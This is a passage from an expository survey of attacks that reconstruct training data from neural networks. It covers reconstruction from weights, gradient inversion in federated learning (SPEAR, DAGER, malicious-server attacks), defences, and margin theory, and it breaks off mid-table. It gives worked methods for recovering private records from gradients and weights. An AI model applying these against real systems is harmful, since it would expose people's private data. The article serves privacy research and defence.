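# Reconstructing training data from neural network weights by simulating training, compared with gradient inversion, model inversion and data extraction

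## What an attacker can try to recover from a trained network

Data reconstruction is the attempt to recover individual records from something that summarises them. The idea is older than modern neural networks. A catalogue of attacks on AI systems by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim, who showed how to rebuild people's entries in a database from statistics about the whole. The US Census Bureau later studied the same danger in its own tables, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the results.

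A neural network's weights depend on the records it was trained on, so someone who has the weights can try to recover those records. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical device that contains a network trained on patients' records. The maker never hands over the records, but an attacker who copies the weights from the device can use them to try to reconstruct the records.

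### How training turns data into weights

A neural network is a long formula that turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of ten labels. The weights are the numbers in the formula that training adjusts. Their values before training, called the starting weights, are often random. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is on an example whose right answer the developer knows. It is near zero when the network gives the correct label a high score. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore lowers the loss.

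Developers usually compute the gradient on a batch, a small group of examples, and average it over the group. One step of gradient descent is then

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell\big(f_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x),\, y\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together, $B$ for the batch and $|B|$ for the number of examples in it. An example consists of an input $x$ and its correct label $y$; $f_\theta(x)$ is the network's output, $\ell$ the loss and $\nabla_\theta$ the gradient. The learning rate $\eta$, often something like 0.01, sets the length of the step. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, so sixty images in batches of twenty make three steps per epoch. The number of epochs varies enormously. Haim and colleagues ran a million of them on 500 images, with every image in every batch, which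 is far more than ordinary practice. The weights after the last step are the final weights.

The examples influence the weights only through the gradients in this formula. Each step adds a small change that depends on the examples in the batch and on the current weights. The final weights are the sum of the starting weights and all these changes, and only this sum remains unless someone saved the intermediate weights.

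Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, treat the whole procedure as a single function. Write $D$ for the training data, $\theta_0$ for the starting weights, $\theta_f$ for the final weights and $H$ for the settings, such as batch size and learning rate. Training is then a map $\mathcal{A}$:

$$\theta_f = \mathcal{A}_H(D;\, \theta_0)$$

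Ignoring rounding, training with the same data, starting weights, settings and batch order gives the same final weights, though the notation omits batch order. Reconstruction tries to invert this map and recover the data, $D = \mathcal{A}_H^{-1}(\theta_f;\, \theta_0)$. If two different training sets lead to the same final weights, this inverse does not exist, because the weights cannot be used to tell the sets apart. SimuDy, proposed by Tian and colleagues, tries to approximate the inverse by simulating training on made-up data and adjusting that data until the simulation ends at the real final weights.

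### Five attacks and what each one needs

Reconstruction from weights means recovering training examples from a network's final weights, with or without its starting weights. It is common for an attacker to have the starting weights in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. If a developer downloads a public model, fine-tunes it on private data and releases the result, both the starting and final weights are public.

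Gradient inversion recovers a batch of training data from the gradient computed on it. The attacker typically gets the gradient from federated learning, where participants keep their data and send only gradients or weight updates to a server. Tian and colleagues describe gradient inversion as the simplest case of reconstruction from weights, where training lasts one step. The change in the weights is then the gradient multiplied by the negative learning rate.

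Model inversion searches for an input that a trained model assigns to a given class with high confidence. It usually produces a typical member of that class. NIST says the resulting images are similar in meaning to the training images, but that the method cannot directly reconstruct the training data.

In training-data extraction, an attacker gets a generative model, which produces text or images, to output material from its training set. With a language model, this can be as simple as typing the opening of a passage and letting the model continue it.

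In membership inference, the attacker already has an example and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. NIST points out that this one fact can be damaging when the training set comes from a study of patients with a rare disease.

| Attack | What the attacker holds | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from weights | The final weights and the network's design; in some versions also the starting weights and training settings | Approximate copies of some training examples |
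| Gradient inversion | The weights and the gradient of one batch | Approximate copies of the examples in that batch |
| Model inversion | A trained classifier and a class label; often also similar public data | A typical member of the class |
| Training-data extraction | A generative model, often only the ability to prompt it | Text or images from the training set, mixed with other output |
| Membership inference | A candidate example and access to the model, often only to its outputs | A yes-or-no judgement, with some error rate |

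Researchers do not use these names uniformly. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey that tests ten attacks on image classifiers, count both model inversion and gradient inversion as data reconstruction and complain that the field has no agreed definition. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group model inversion with membership inference and training-data extraction, as attacks that use a model to learn about its training data. Either grouping is reasonable, but success with one attack is weak evidence about another. For example, a search that produces a convincing generic frog does not show that an attacker can recover a particular photograph of a frog.

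In the survey by Wen and colleagues, access to the model and knowledge of the data partly substitute for each other. Attackers who can read the weights (white-box access) can attempt several of the attacks with no data of their own. The two attacks that only query the model (black-box access) need images from the same source as the training set or a similar one.

The survey also calls membership inference a decision problem and reconstruction a search problem. In principle, an attacker with a perfect membership test could reconstruct the data by testing every possible image, but there are too many to test. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. Actual membership tests also make mistakes. Useful reconstruction therefore needs some signal that guides the search towards the data, and most of that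 signal has to come from the weights.

### Counting unknowns against weights

Whether the weights hold enough information for this depends partly on how many weights there are compared with the number of unknown values in the training data. Suppose a network predicts $wx + b$ from a single number $x$, with $w$ and $b$ both starting at zero. The loss is the squared error, the learning rate is 0.1, and training consists of one step on one example, $x = 2$ with correct answer $y = 3$. The step moves $w$ to 1.2 and $b$ to 0.6. An attacker who sees only these two numbers can divide the first by the second and get $x = 2$ exactly, because the gradient for $w$ is always $x$ times the gradient for $b$. The size of $b$ then gives $y = 3$. If the network had no $b$, the attacker would have only one equation for two unknowns. The weight $w = 1.2$ would show that the product of $x$ and $y$ is 6, but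 1 and 6 would fit as well as 2 and 3.

Real networks seem to give an attacker far more equations than unknowns. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That is 3,072 numbers per image and 307,200 for a training set of 100 images. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has about 11.2 million weights when its last layer is sized for ten classes. Replaying training on a guessed data set must reproduce every final weight, so there are roughly 36 equations for every unknown pixel value.

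Tian and colleagues call the inverse problem over-determined for this reason. Haim and colleagues make a similar argument about different equations, which involve only the final weights, and offer it as an intuition for why their method might work.

This argument has yet to be tested, and the attacker's advantage of having more weights than unknowns shrinks with every image added. For the ten-class ResNet-18 it disappears at about 3,600 images, and the full CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images has 153.6 million unknowns, many more than the network has weights. The break-even point is also not a strict limit. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so an image contains less information than 3,072 independent numbers would, which helps the attacker. But the equations are not as simple as those for $w$ and $b$. Many of them may repeat each other, and a nonlinear system can have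 many solutions even when it has more equations than unknowns. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that infinitely many false training sets can satisfy the equations that Haim and colleagues use.

### Memorisation, priors and resemblance

Memorisation is the storing in the weights of information about particular training examples, beyond general patterns. Wen and colleagues use a definition by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman that makes part of this measurable. For an example $(x_i, y_i)$ in a training set $D$,

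$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training on } D] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ after training on } D \text{ without example } i]$$

The probabilities are over the randomness of training. Suppose networks trained with a certain blurred photograph label it correctly 95 times in 100, and networks trained without it only 20 times in 100. The score is the difference, 0.75. General patterns were not enough to label the photograph, so the weights must hold something specific to it. That might be only a cue that ties the photograph to its label, so a high score does not imply that the pixels are recoverable.

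More data tends to lower the score. Wen and colleagues report 1.000 for a network trained on 1,000 celebrity portraits and 0.301 for the same design trained on 20,000. But some memorisation may be unavoidable. NIST cites Feldman's result that near-optimal accuracy can require memorising training labels.

A prior is what the attacker knows about the data in advance. Haim and colleagues used a weak one, the range that pixel values must fall in. Tian and colleagues add a penalty for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, because natural photographs are mostly smooth. Some model-inversion attacks use a strong prior, searching only the outputs of an image generator that the attacker has trained on similar pictures. Almost anything the generator produces looks real, so a strong prior improves the pictures but makes it harder to tell how much of a picture came from the weights.

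To compare a reconstruction with a real image, most of this literature uses SSIM, the structural similarity index. It slides a small window over both images and computes, at each position,

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

$x$ and $y$ are the two image patches, $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance (a measure of contrast) and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is large when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by numbers close to zero. The final score, averaged over all windows, equals 1 only for identical images and is close to 0 when the patterns have nothing in common. Slightly brightening a whole photograph barely changes the score, while blurring lowers it much more, which is roughly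 how people judge such changes. Haim and colleagues treat a score above 0.4 as a good reconstruction.

SSIM compares one pair of images, and the choice of pair can make an attack look better than it is. Haim and colleagues ran their search 100 times, each time making twice as many candidates as there were training images, which comes to 100,000 candidates for 500 training images. They then picked the best candidates by their SSIM with the real training images. This is a fair test of whether the weights contain the information at all, but a real attacker has no training images to compare against. Wen and colleagues object to the practice for this reason and require that any selection make no use of the target data.

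They also found a second difficulty, which is that average SSIM can rise even when a network has memorised less. DeepDream, a model-inversion method that favours smooth images, scored an average SSIM of 0.079 against the network trained on 1,000 portraits and 0.346 against the one trained on 20,000, which had memorised far less. Over the same range, the share of training images that were the closest match to at least one reconstruction fell from 100% to under 7%. The most likely explanation is that smooth, generic faces resemble at least one portrait in a large enough training set.

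A reconstructed image can look sharp and natural without being a training image. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, split CIFAR-10 into two parts, trained simple classifiers on one part, and then searched for images that would lead training to the same final weights. Starting the search from noise produced noise, and starting it from photographs in the other part, which the classifiers had never seen, returned those photographs almost unchanged. In both cases, training on the result gave weights close to the classifiers' actual final weights. The classifiers had at most one hidden layer, and the search did not use their initial weights, so the result does not settle what happens when an attacker has those weights.

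Runkel and colleagues also tried an existing attack on a deeper network, with three layers of weights, and picked out five reconstructions that could all pass for training images. Four were among the ten reconstructions that most resembled a real training image, but the fifth ranked 51st. They could tell it from the other four only by comparing all five with the training set.

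## Gradient inversion: recovering data from a single training step

In gradient inversion, the attacker works from the gradient of one training step and the weights used to compute it. Together these are a simpler record of training than the final weights.

### Why federated learning exposes gradients

Outsiders rarely get hold of a gradient when a company trains a model on its own computers, but in federated learning the server routinely receives gradients. The server sends the current weights to the participants, called clients, which may be phones or hospitals. Each client computes a gradient on its own records and sends it back, and the server combines the gradients to update the weights. Google has used federated learning for its phone keyboard.

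Under FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), each client treats its data as one batch and sends one gradient. Under FedAvg (federated averaging), each client trains for several steps and sends its new weights. The server can subtract the weights it sent out, but this gives only the total change over all the client's steps. FedAvg needs less communication, and it and its variants are more common in practice, according to *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues, 2026). Most published attacks, however, assume FedSGD.

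The attacker is usually whoever runs the server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol and tries to reconstruct data from what it receives. A malicious server also changes the weights or the network's design before sending them out. Clients can also attack each other. Rashid and colleagues used the intermediate versions of a language model that every client receives, without any gradients, to recover up to 71% of the private text they targeted. Their attack is closer to training-data extraction than to gradient inversion.

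*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project did not continue. The size of the risk was hard to judge because the model used tables of patient data, whereas most research on gradient inversion concerns images.

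### Recovering one example by division

For a single example, division may be enough, as it was for the one-input model in the previous section. The same trick works for a layer with many inputs. A fully connected layer computes each output as a weighted sum of all its inputs plus a constant, the bias. For output number $i$,

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j + b_i$$

The loss depends on $W_{ij}$ and $b_i$ only through $z_i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z_i$. Raising $b_i$ slightly raises $z_i$ by the same amount, so the gradient for $b_i$ is $\delta_i$. Raising $W_{ij}$ slightly raises $z_i$ by $x_j$ times that amount, so the gradient for $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i x_j$. Dividing the second by the first gives the input:

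$$x_j = \frac{\partial \ell/\partial W_{ij}}{\partial \ell/\partial b_i} \qquad \text{whenever } \delta_i \neq 0$$

Suppose the input is $(2, -0.5)$ and the bias gradient at some output is $-0.5$. The weight gradient at that output is then $(-1, 0.25)$. The attacker divides both numbers by the bias gradient and recovers the input exactly.

The attacker doesn't need the label or the weights for this, and one output of the layer is enough. Wang, Lee and Lei (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably*, trace the observation to a 2018 paper by Phong and colleagues. If the layer is the first in the network, $x$ is the private record itself; otherwise, it is the earlier layers' output for that record. Other researchers later found ways to work back through convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, but these methods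 handle only one example at a time.

The division stops working with a batch of only two examples. Suppose the second example is $(1, 1.5)$ and also has a bias gradient of $-0.5$, so its weight gradient is $(-0.5, -0.75)$. The client sends the averages over the two examples, $(-0.75, -0.25)$ for the weights and $-0.5$ for the bias. Dividing gives $(1.5, 0.5)$, halfway between the two examples. If the second example's bias gradient were $+0.25$, the division would give $(3, -2.5)$, which doesn't lie between them.

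An exception arises in the many networks that pass each output through ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. An example that makes an output negative adds nothing to the gradient there. So if only one example in the batch makes an output positive, division at that output returns that example exactly. Several of the stronger attacks depend on this.

### Searching for a batch with a matching gradient

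For larger batches, most attacks search instead. The attacker has the weights and can therefore compute the gradient that any invented batch would produce. The aim is to find a dummy batch $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$ whose gradient matches the real one, $g^*$:

$$\min_{\hat{x},\,\hat{y}} \; D\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(\hat{x}, \hat{y}),\, g^*\big) + \lambda R(\hat{x})$$

$D$ is a measure of distance between two gradients. $R$ is an optional penalty on unnatural-looking images, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The search goes as follows:

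1. The attacker fills a dummy batch with random noise, using as many examples as the real batch has.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss on the dummy batch, as the client did on the real one.
3. The attacker measures the distance between the two gradients.
4. The attacker works out how that distance would change if each dummy pixel changed slightly. This means differentiating a gradient, so it costs more than an ordinary training step.
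5. The attacker shifts every pixel a little in the direction that reduces the distance, and returns to step 2.

In the small model from the previous section, which predicts $wx + b$ with both weights at zero, the training example was $x = 2$ with correct answer 3, and the real gradient was $-12$ for $w$ and $-6$ for $b$. Suppose the attacker knows the answer is 3 and starts the search at $\hat{x} = 1$, where the dummy gradient is $-6$ for both weights. The squared distance to the real gradient is $36(\hat{x} - 2)^2$. At $\hat{x} = 1$ it is 36 and its slope is $-72$. Subtracting 0.01 times the slope from $\hat{x}$ moves it to 1.72, where the distance is only 2.8. The next update moves it to 1.92. In a real network the distance is a far more complicated function of the pixels, and the search can stall at images that look nothing like the real ones. Guo, Wang and colleagues ran 24,000 updates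 per attack in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025).

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced the method in 2019 in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. They used Euclidean distance with no penalty and searched for images and labels together. Their public code targeted LeNet, a small early image network.

In 2020 Zhao and colleagues showed that the attacker can often get the label without a search, from the signs of the gradient in the last layer. A classifier turns its last outputs into a probability for each class. With the standard loss, the gradient at each output is the predicted probability for that class, minus 1 if the class is the correct one. With a single example, only the correct class therefore has a negative gradient. Most later attacks assume the labels are known and search only for the images.

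Geiping and colleagues changed the distance in the same year. They used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two gradients and ignores their lengths, and added a penalty on total variation:

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; 1 - \frac{\langle g(\hat{x}),\, g^* \rangle}{\|g(\hat{x})\|\,\|g^*\|} + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\Big(|\hat{x}_{i+1,j} - \hat{x}_{i,j}| + |\hat{x}_{i,j+1} - \hat{x}_{i,j}|\Big)$$

Here $g(\hat{x})$ is the dummy gradient. The first term is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The sum is the total variation, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, as SimuDy does. With this loss, the attack worked on larger images and on ResNets, a family of deeper networks. This is still the standard version of the attack.

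Yin and colleagues went back to Euclidean distance in 2021 and reported recovering images from batches of up to 48. They assumed that the attacker also had the batch normalisation statistics, the mean and variance over the current batch that many networks use to rescale their internal values. They penalised dummy images whose statistics didn't match, along with large pixel values, high total variation and disagreement between searches from different starting points. Clients need not send these statistics, and *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) ranks this assumption among the strongest in the field, second only to a malicious server.

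Other attacks search the outputs of an image generator, as some model-inversion attacks do. Guo and colleagues tested one of them, GGL, by replacing the real gradient with random noise. Given the right label, GGL still produced images of the right kind of object, so those images came from the generator and the label, not from the gradient.

### Recovering a whole batch exactly

The search attacks show what a particular search can find. They do not settle whether a gradient identifies its batch at all. Wang, Lee and Lei proved that it can, for certain networks. In the simplest case, their network has one hidden layer of $m$ units with random weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$, and gives every unit the same weight in the output. The gradient for the output weight of unit $j$ is

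$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x_i)$$

where $B$ is the batch size, $\sigma$ the activation function and $r_i$ the network's error on example $i$. Each hidden unit therefore gives one measurement of the whole batch along a random direction. Wang and colleagues combine these measurements into an estimate of a three-dimensional table of numbers, a weighted sum of terms $x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i$, whose entries are products of three coordinates of one example. A two-dimensional table of this kind can usually be split into such terms in many ways. A three-dimensional one can be split in only one way if the examples are linearly independent, so the split reveals the examples.

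Wang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the batch has at most on the order of $d^{1/4}$ examples, where $d$ is the number of values per example, and the layer has more than about $d$ units. The error then shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of units. The activation function must also be nonlinear, because with a linear one the gradient reveals only the weighted sum $\sum_i r_i x_i$, and no method can separate the examples. The main experiments used only two artificial examples and a network with 5,000 hidden units. But the theorem proves, as the image experiments could not, that a gradient can expose data at random weights, before the network has memorised anything.

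*SPEAR*, an attack published in 2024, recovers batches of real images exactly from an honest-but-curious position. *SPEAR* (2024) starts from the fact that the weight gradient of a fully connected layer is a product of two matrices,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W} = \Delta X^{\top}$$

where the columns of $X$ are the examples in the batch and $\Delta$ holds the $\delta$ values, with a row for each output and a column for each example. The attacker can easily factor the gradient into some product $LR$ of the same shape. But for any invertible matrix $Q$, the pair $LQ$ and $Q^{-1}R$ is an equally valid factorisation, and only one choice of $Q$ gives the real $\Delta$ and $X$.

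The attacker can identify the right $Q$ by the zeros that ReLU produces. In an untrained network, about half of the entries of $\Delta$ are zero, while a wrong $Q$ mixes the columns and removes most of the zeros. With $b$ examples, the attacker picks $b - 1$ rows of $L$ at random and solves for the direction whose product with each of them is zero. If one example is inactive at all the chosen outputs, this direction is that example's column of $Q$ up to scale, and the bias gradient gives the scale. To check a guess, the attacker counts the zeros it produces. With two examples, one row is enough, which is the exception described above, where only one example activates an output.

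The method recovered batches of up to about 25 ImageNet photographs exactly, in about a minute per batch, from fully connected networks with up to nine layers. It needs a fully connected layer and a batch smaller than the layer's width. Its running time grows exponentially with the batch size $b$, because the chance that a random set of rows works is about $b/2^{b-1}$. This chance is 1 in 51 for ten images, 1 in 670,000 for 25 and about 1 in 11 trillion for 50.

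Attackers can recover much larger batches of text than of images. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of $d$ numbers, its embedding. Pixel values are practically continuous, but each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can test every token in turn. *DAGER* (2024) uses the gradient of the first attention layer, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, for this test. The columns of that gradient are combinations of the embeddings in the batch. If the batch has fewer than $d$ tokens, the columns fill only part of the $d$-dimensional space, and that part contains the embeddings from the batch and almost certainly no others.

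For example, if embeddings have three dimensions and a batch has two tokens, the gradient's columns all lie in one plane, which contains the embeddings of those two tokens. The embedding of any other token almost certainly lies outside that plane.

The first stage of the attack finds which tokens occur at each position. The second builds sentences from them one token at a time, using the gradient of the second attention layer to test whether each partial sentence is right. Splitting the search into two stages makes it feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{47}$ possible texts of ten tokens, but the first stage needs only 500,000 tests. In experiments on GPT-2, BERT and Llama 2, the attack recovered batches of up to 128 texts. Its ROUGE scores, which measure how many words and word pairs the recovered and original texts share, were above 0.99 out of 1.

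The limit on the total number of tokens is strict, but an attacker can still recover a lot of text within it, and more from larger models. The smallest Llama 2 has $d = 4{,}096$, so 128 texts could average almost 32 tokens each. That is enough for many messages and short records, but not for the batches used to train large models from scratch, which can contain millions of tokens. Du and colleagues, writing shortly before this attack appeared, judged that gradient inversion posed only a limited threat to language models, but that judgement no longer holds for fine-tuning on small batches of short texts.

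### How the attacks fare under realistic conditions

For images, the evidence since 2024 is much less favourable to attackers. Du and colleagues ran four search attacks against a ResNet-18, using batches of 1 to 100 images at resolutions from 32 by 32 to 512 by 512 pixels. The attacks worked well only on batches of fewer than about 30 images, each smaller than 64 by 64 pixels. Even a recognisable reconstruction may lack the private part. In pictures of clocks, for example, the attacks recovered the outline of the clock but not the time.

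Reconstruction quality also depends on how many images in the batch share a label. Guo and colleagues attacked batches of four CIFAR-10 images and varied this number. The reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.74 when all the labels were different and 0.41 when all four were the same. Images of the same class produce similar gradients, which makes them harder to separate during the search.

Valadi and colleagues tested five newer networks on full-size ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker had the easiest case, a single image with a known label. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, with an SSIM of 0.39, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction to noise. ConvNeXt-T scored 0.34 although its reconstruction showed only faint colours and no object, so SSIM is a poor guide here. The study is limited because it used one target image per setting and gave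 the attacker no image generator. Valadi and colleagues also warn that small networks working on low-resolution medical images resemble the designs they found vulnerable.

Normalisation explains part of the resistance. During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch, which ties every part of the gradient to the unknown images. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, found earlier attacks impractical when clients update these statistics, and built a new attack for that case. Valadi and colleagues strengthened this type of attack by calculating the batch's exact statistics from the running averages that clients return. A running average typically combines 90% of the old value with 10% of the new one, so if the server sent a mean of 0.50 and got back 0.52, the batch mean must have been 0.70.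 Using the exact statistics raised the SSIM on one ResNet-18 only from 0.03 to 0.05. When Valadi and colleagues fixed the statistics in advance, which clients do not normally do in training, a ResNet-18 that had resisted the attack became vulnerable.

Networks also become harder to attack as they learn. Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks throughout 100 rounds of federated training and found high risk only in the early rounds. For one of them, VGG-11, the reconstructions showed nothing private after about 15 rounds. Guo and colleagues attribute this to trained networks producing similar gradients for different images. Longer training should instead help an attacker who reconstructs data from the final weights, because that method depends on what the network has memorised.

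Several local steps make reconstruction harder, because the server receives only their total. Du and colleagues measured the effect with LPIPS, a score of how different two images look, where 0 means identical. They treat any reconstruction that scores above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

| Local steps before the client reports | LPIPS, four CIFAR-10 images | LPIPS, eight CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|
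| 1 | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.117 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.227 |

Real clients often take hundreds of steps. An attacker who knows the client's settings can replay its local steps on the dummy data, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. Du and colleagues found almost no benefit over one epoch of ten small batches. When Guo and colleagues simulated clients that trained for five epochs in batches of 16, replaying the steps raised the SSIM from 0.13 to 0.53. They call the result unsatisfactory, but it is above the 0.4 that Haim and colleagues count as a good reconstruction.

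It is not clear why the searches fail. Wang, Lee and Lei argue that if the gradient identifies the batch, the search is probably the problem. Valadi and colleagues think the gradients of modern networks do not reveal the image in a usable form. To test this, they moved from random noise towards the real image in small steps, checking each time whether the step reduced the gradient distance more than any of ten random steps of the same size. For three object-detection networks in normal training, one of the random steps reduced it more about nine times in ten, so the distance could not guide a search starting from noise. For ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, the step towards the image almost always reduced it most, but the attack still failed. Valadi and colleagues suspect that many different images match those gradients about equally well.

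A failed search for the training images is weak evidence that the data is safe. ConvNeXt-T has roughly 28 million weights and a full-size image has about 150,000 values, so the gradient gives far more equations than unknowns for a single image. SPEAR also recovered a batch of 20 images exactly where the search by Geiping and colleagues gave only approximate ones. Qu and Xu similarly argue in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* that research on defences often cannot tell a good defence from a weak attack. Their stronger attack changed how well some defences appeared to work.

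### Malicious servers, secure aggregation and other defences

A malicious server can avoid the search by making the division work. Guo and colleagues tested an attack called Robbing the Fed, which adds a fully connected layer at the front of the network. Each unit in the layer measures the same property of an image, such as its average brightness, and is active only if the value exceeds the unit's own cutoff.

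The two examples from earlier, $(2, -0.5)$ and $(1, 1.5)$, have averages of 0.75 and 1.25. A unit with cutoff 0.5 is active for both, and its averaged gradients are $(-0.75, -0.25)$ for the weights and $-0.5$ for the bias. A unit with cutoff 1 is active only for the second example, and its averaged gradients are $(-0.25, -0.375)$ and $-0.25$. The server designs the layer so that an example has the same $\delta$ at every unit it activates. Subtracting the second unit's gradients from the first's therefore removes the second example, leaving $(-0.5, 0.125)$ for the weights and $-0.25$ for the bias. Dividing the weight difference by the bias difference gives $(2, -0.5)$, the first example.

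With 1,000 such units, the attack exactly recovered 60 images from a batch of 64 on CIFAR-10 and 61 on ImageNet. But for full-size ImageNet images, the extra layer needs at least 150 million weights, while the ResNet-18 behind it has about 11 million, so a client that inspects the network would notice. Other malicious attacks keep the network's design and alter its weights so that one example dominates the batch's gradient. Guo and colleagues consider these detectable too, and recommend that clients check what the server sends, though this protects only clients that do so.

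Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual gradients. Clients agree on secret random numbers that cancel when the server adds up their messages. Suppose one entry of the gradient is 3 for one client and 5 for another, and their shared secret is 40. The first sends 43 and the second sends $-35$. The server learns only that the two values total 8.

Against an honest-but-curious server, this works like a much larger batch. If 100 clients each use eight images, the server has the gradient of 800 images, far more than SPEAR or the search attacks have handled. DAGER would work only if all the clients' texts together stayed under its token limit. The protection requires extra computation and communication, and it sets no formal limit on what the server can learn from the total, which is a particular concern if only a few clients take part.

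A malicious server can get around secure aggregation by sending clients different models. In one attack, the server chooses each client's weights so that the total of the updates reveals one chosen client's update. In another, called LOKI, the server gives each client its own version of an added layer and uses the differences to separate the clients' gradients within the total. Clients could detect either attack by comparing the models they received.

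Clients can also alter their gradients before sending them. Du and colleagues found that rounding each number to two bits stopped the search attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, while accuracy fell by no more than 5%. Clipping, which shortens long gradients, had almost no effect on the attacks, even when it was strong enough to reduce accuracy considerably. This is probably because clipping does not change a gradient's direction, so it does not hinder an attack that matches directions. These tests covered only attacks on images, so they do not show whether rounding would stop an exact attack on text. Adding noise can give a formal guarantee against all of these attacks, with some loss of accuracy.

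## Reconstruction from the final weights alone

Gradient inversion requires knowing the weights at which the client computed the gradient. An attacker who has only the final weights doesn't know the weights at which most training steps started, and so needs an equation that links the final weights directly to the training data. For some networks, theory about the outcome of long training provides such an equation.

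### Where long training leads

Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes with labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and its output $\Phi(\theta; x)$ is a single number whose sign gives the predicted class. The product $q = y\,\Phi(\theta; x)$ is positive if the prediction is right and grows as the output moves further to the correct side of zero. The logistic loss on an example, $\log(1 + e^{-q})$, is about 0.69 at $q = 0$ and approaches zero as $q$ grows, but never reaches it.

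A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$:

$$\Phi(c\,\theta; x) = c^{L}\,\Phi(\theta; x)$$

In a fully connected ReLU network without biases, $L$ is the number of layers, so doubling every weight of a three-layer network makes its output eight times as large. Convolutional networks can also be homogeneous. Biases after the first layer break homogeneity, and so do skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are the defining feature of ResNets.

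Once a homogeneous network labels every training example correctly, scaling up all the weights by the same factor increases every $q$ and lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, but their direction $\theta / \|\theta\|$ can converge, where $\|\theta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The direction alone determines which class the network predicts.

Many directions classify a training set correctly. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that training prefers some of them. They studied the margin, which is the smallest $q$ in the training set, and divided it by $\|\theta\|^L$ so that simply enlarging the weights could not increase it. Their main result concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies once the summed loss has fallen below 0.69,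 when every example must have the right label, because a single wrong one would contribute at least that much. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. Any direction that the weights keep returning to is the direction of a KKT point, a candidate solution of this problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \geq 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i$$

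Finding the shortest weights that give every example a $q$ of at least 1 is called the maximum-margin problem, because those weights point in the direction with the largest normalised margin. Lyu and Li had not ruled out that the direction of the weights might never settle during training, but Ji and Telgarsky (2020) proved in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* that it converges for homogeneous networks made of standard layers. Researchers use the term implicit bias for a preference of this kind, which comes from the training method and not from the loss.

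### The four KKT conditions

A KKT point satisfies conditions that a best solution would normally satisfy, but it need not be the best. The weights $\theta$ are a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem if each training example has a number $\lambda_i$ such that all four of these hold:

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$ | The weights are a weighted sum of the output's gradients at the training examples |
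| Primal feasibility | $y_i\,\Phi(\theta; x_i) \geq 1$ | Every example has a $q$ of at least 1 |
| Dual feasibility | $\lambda_i \geq 0$ | No example counts negatively |
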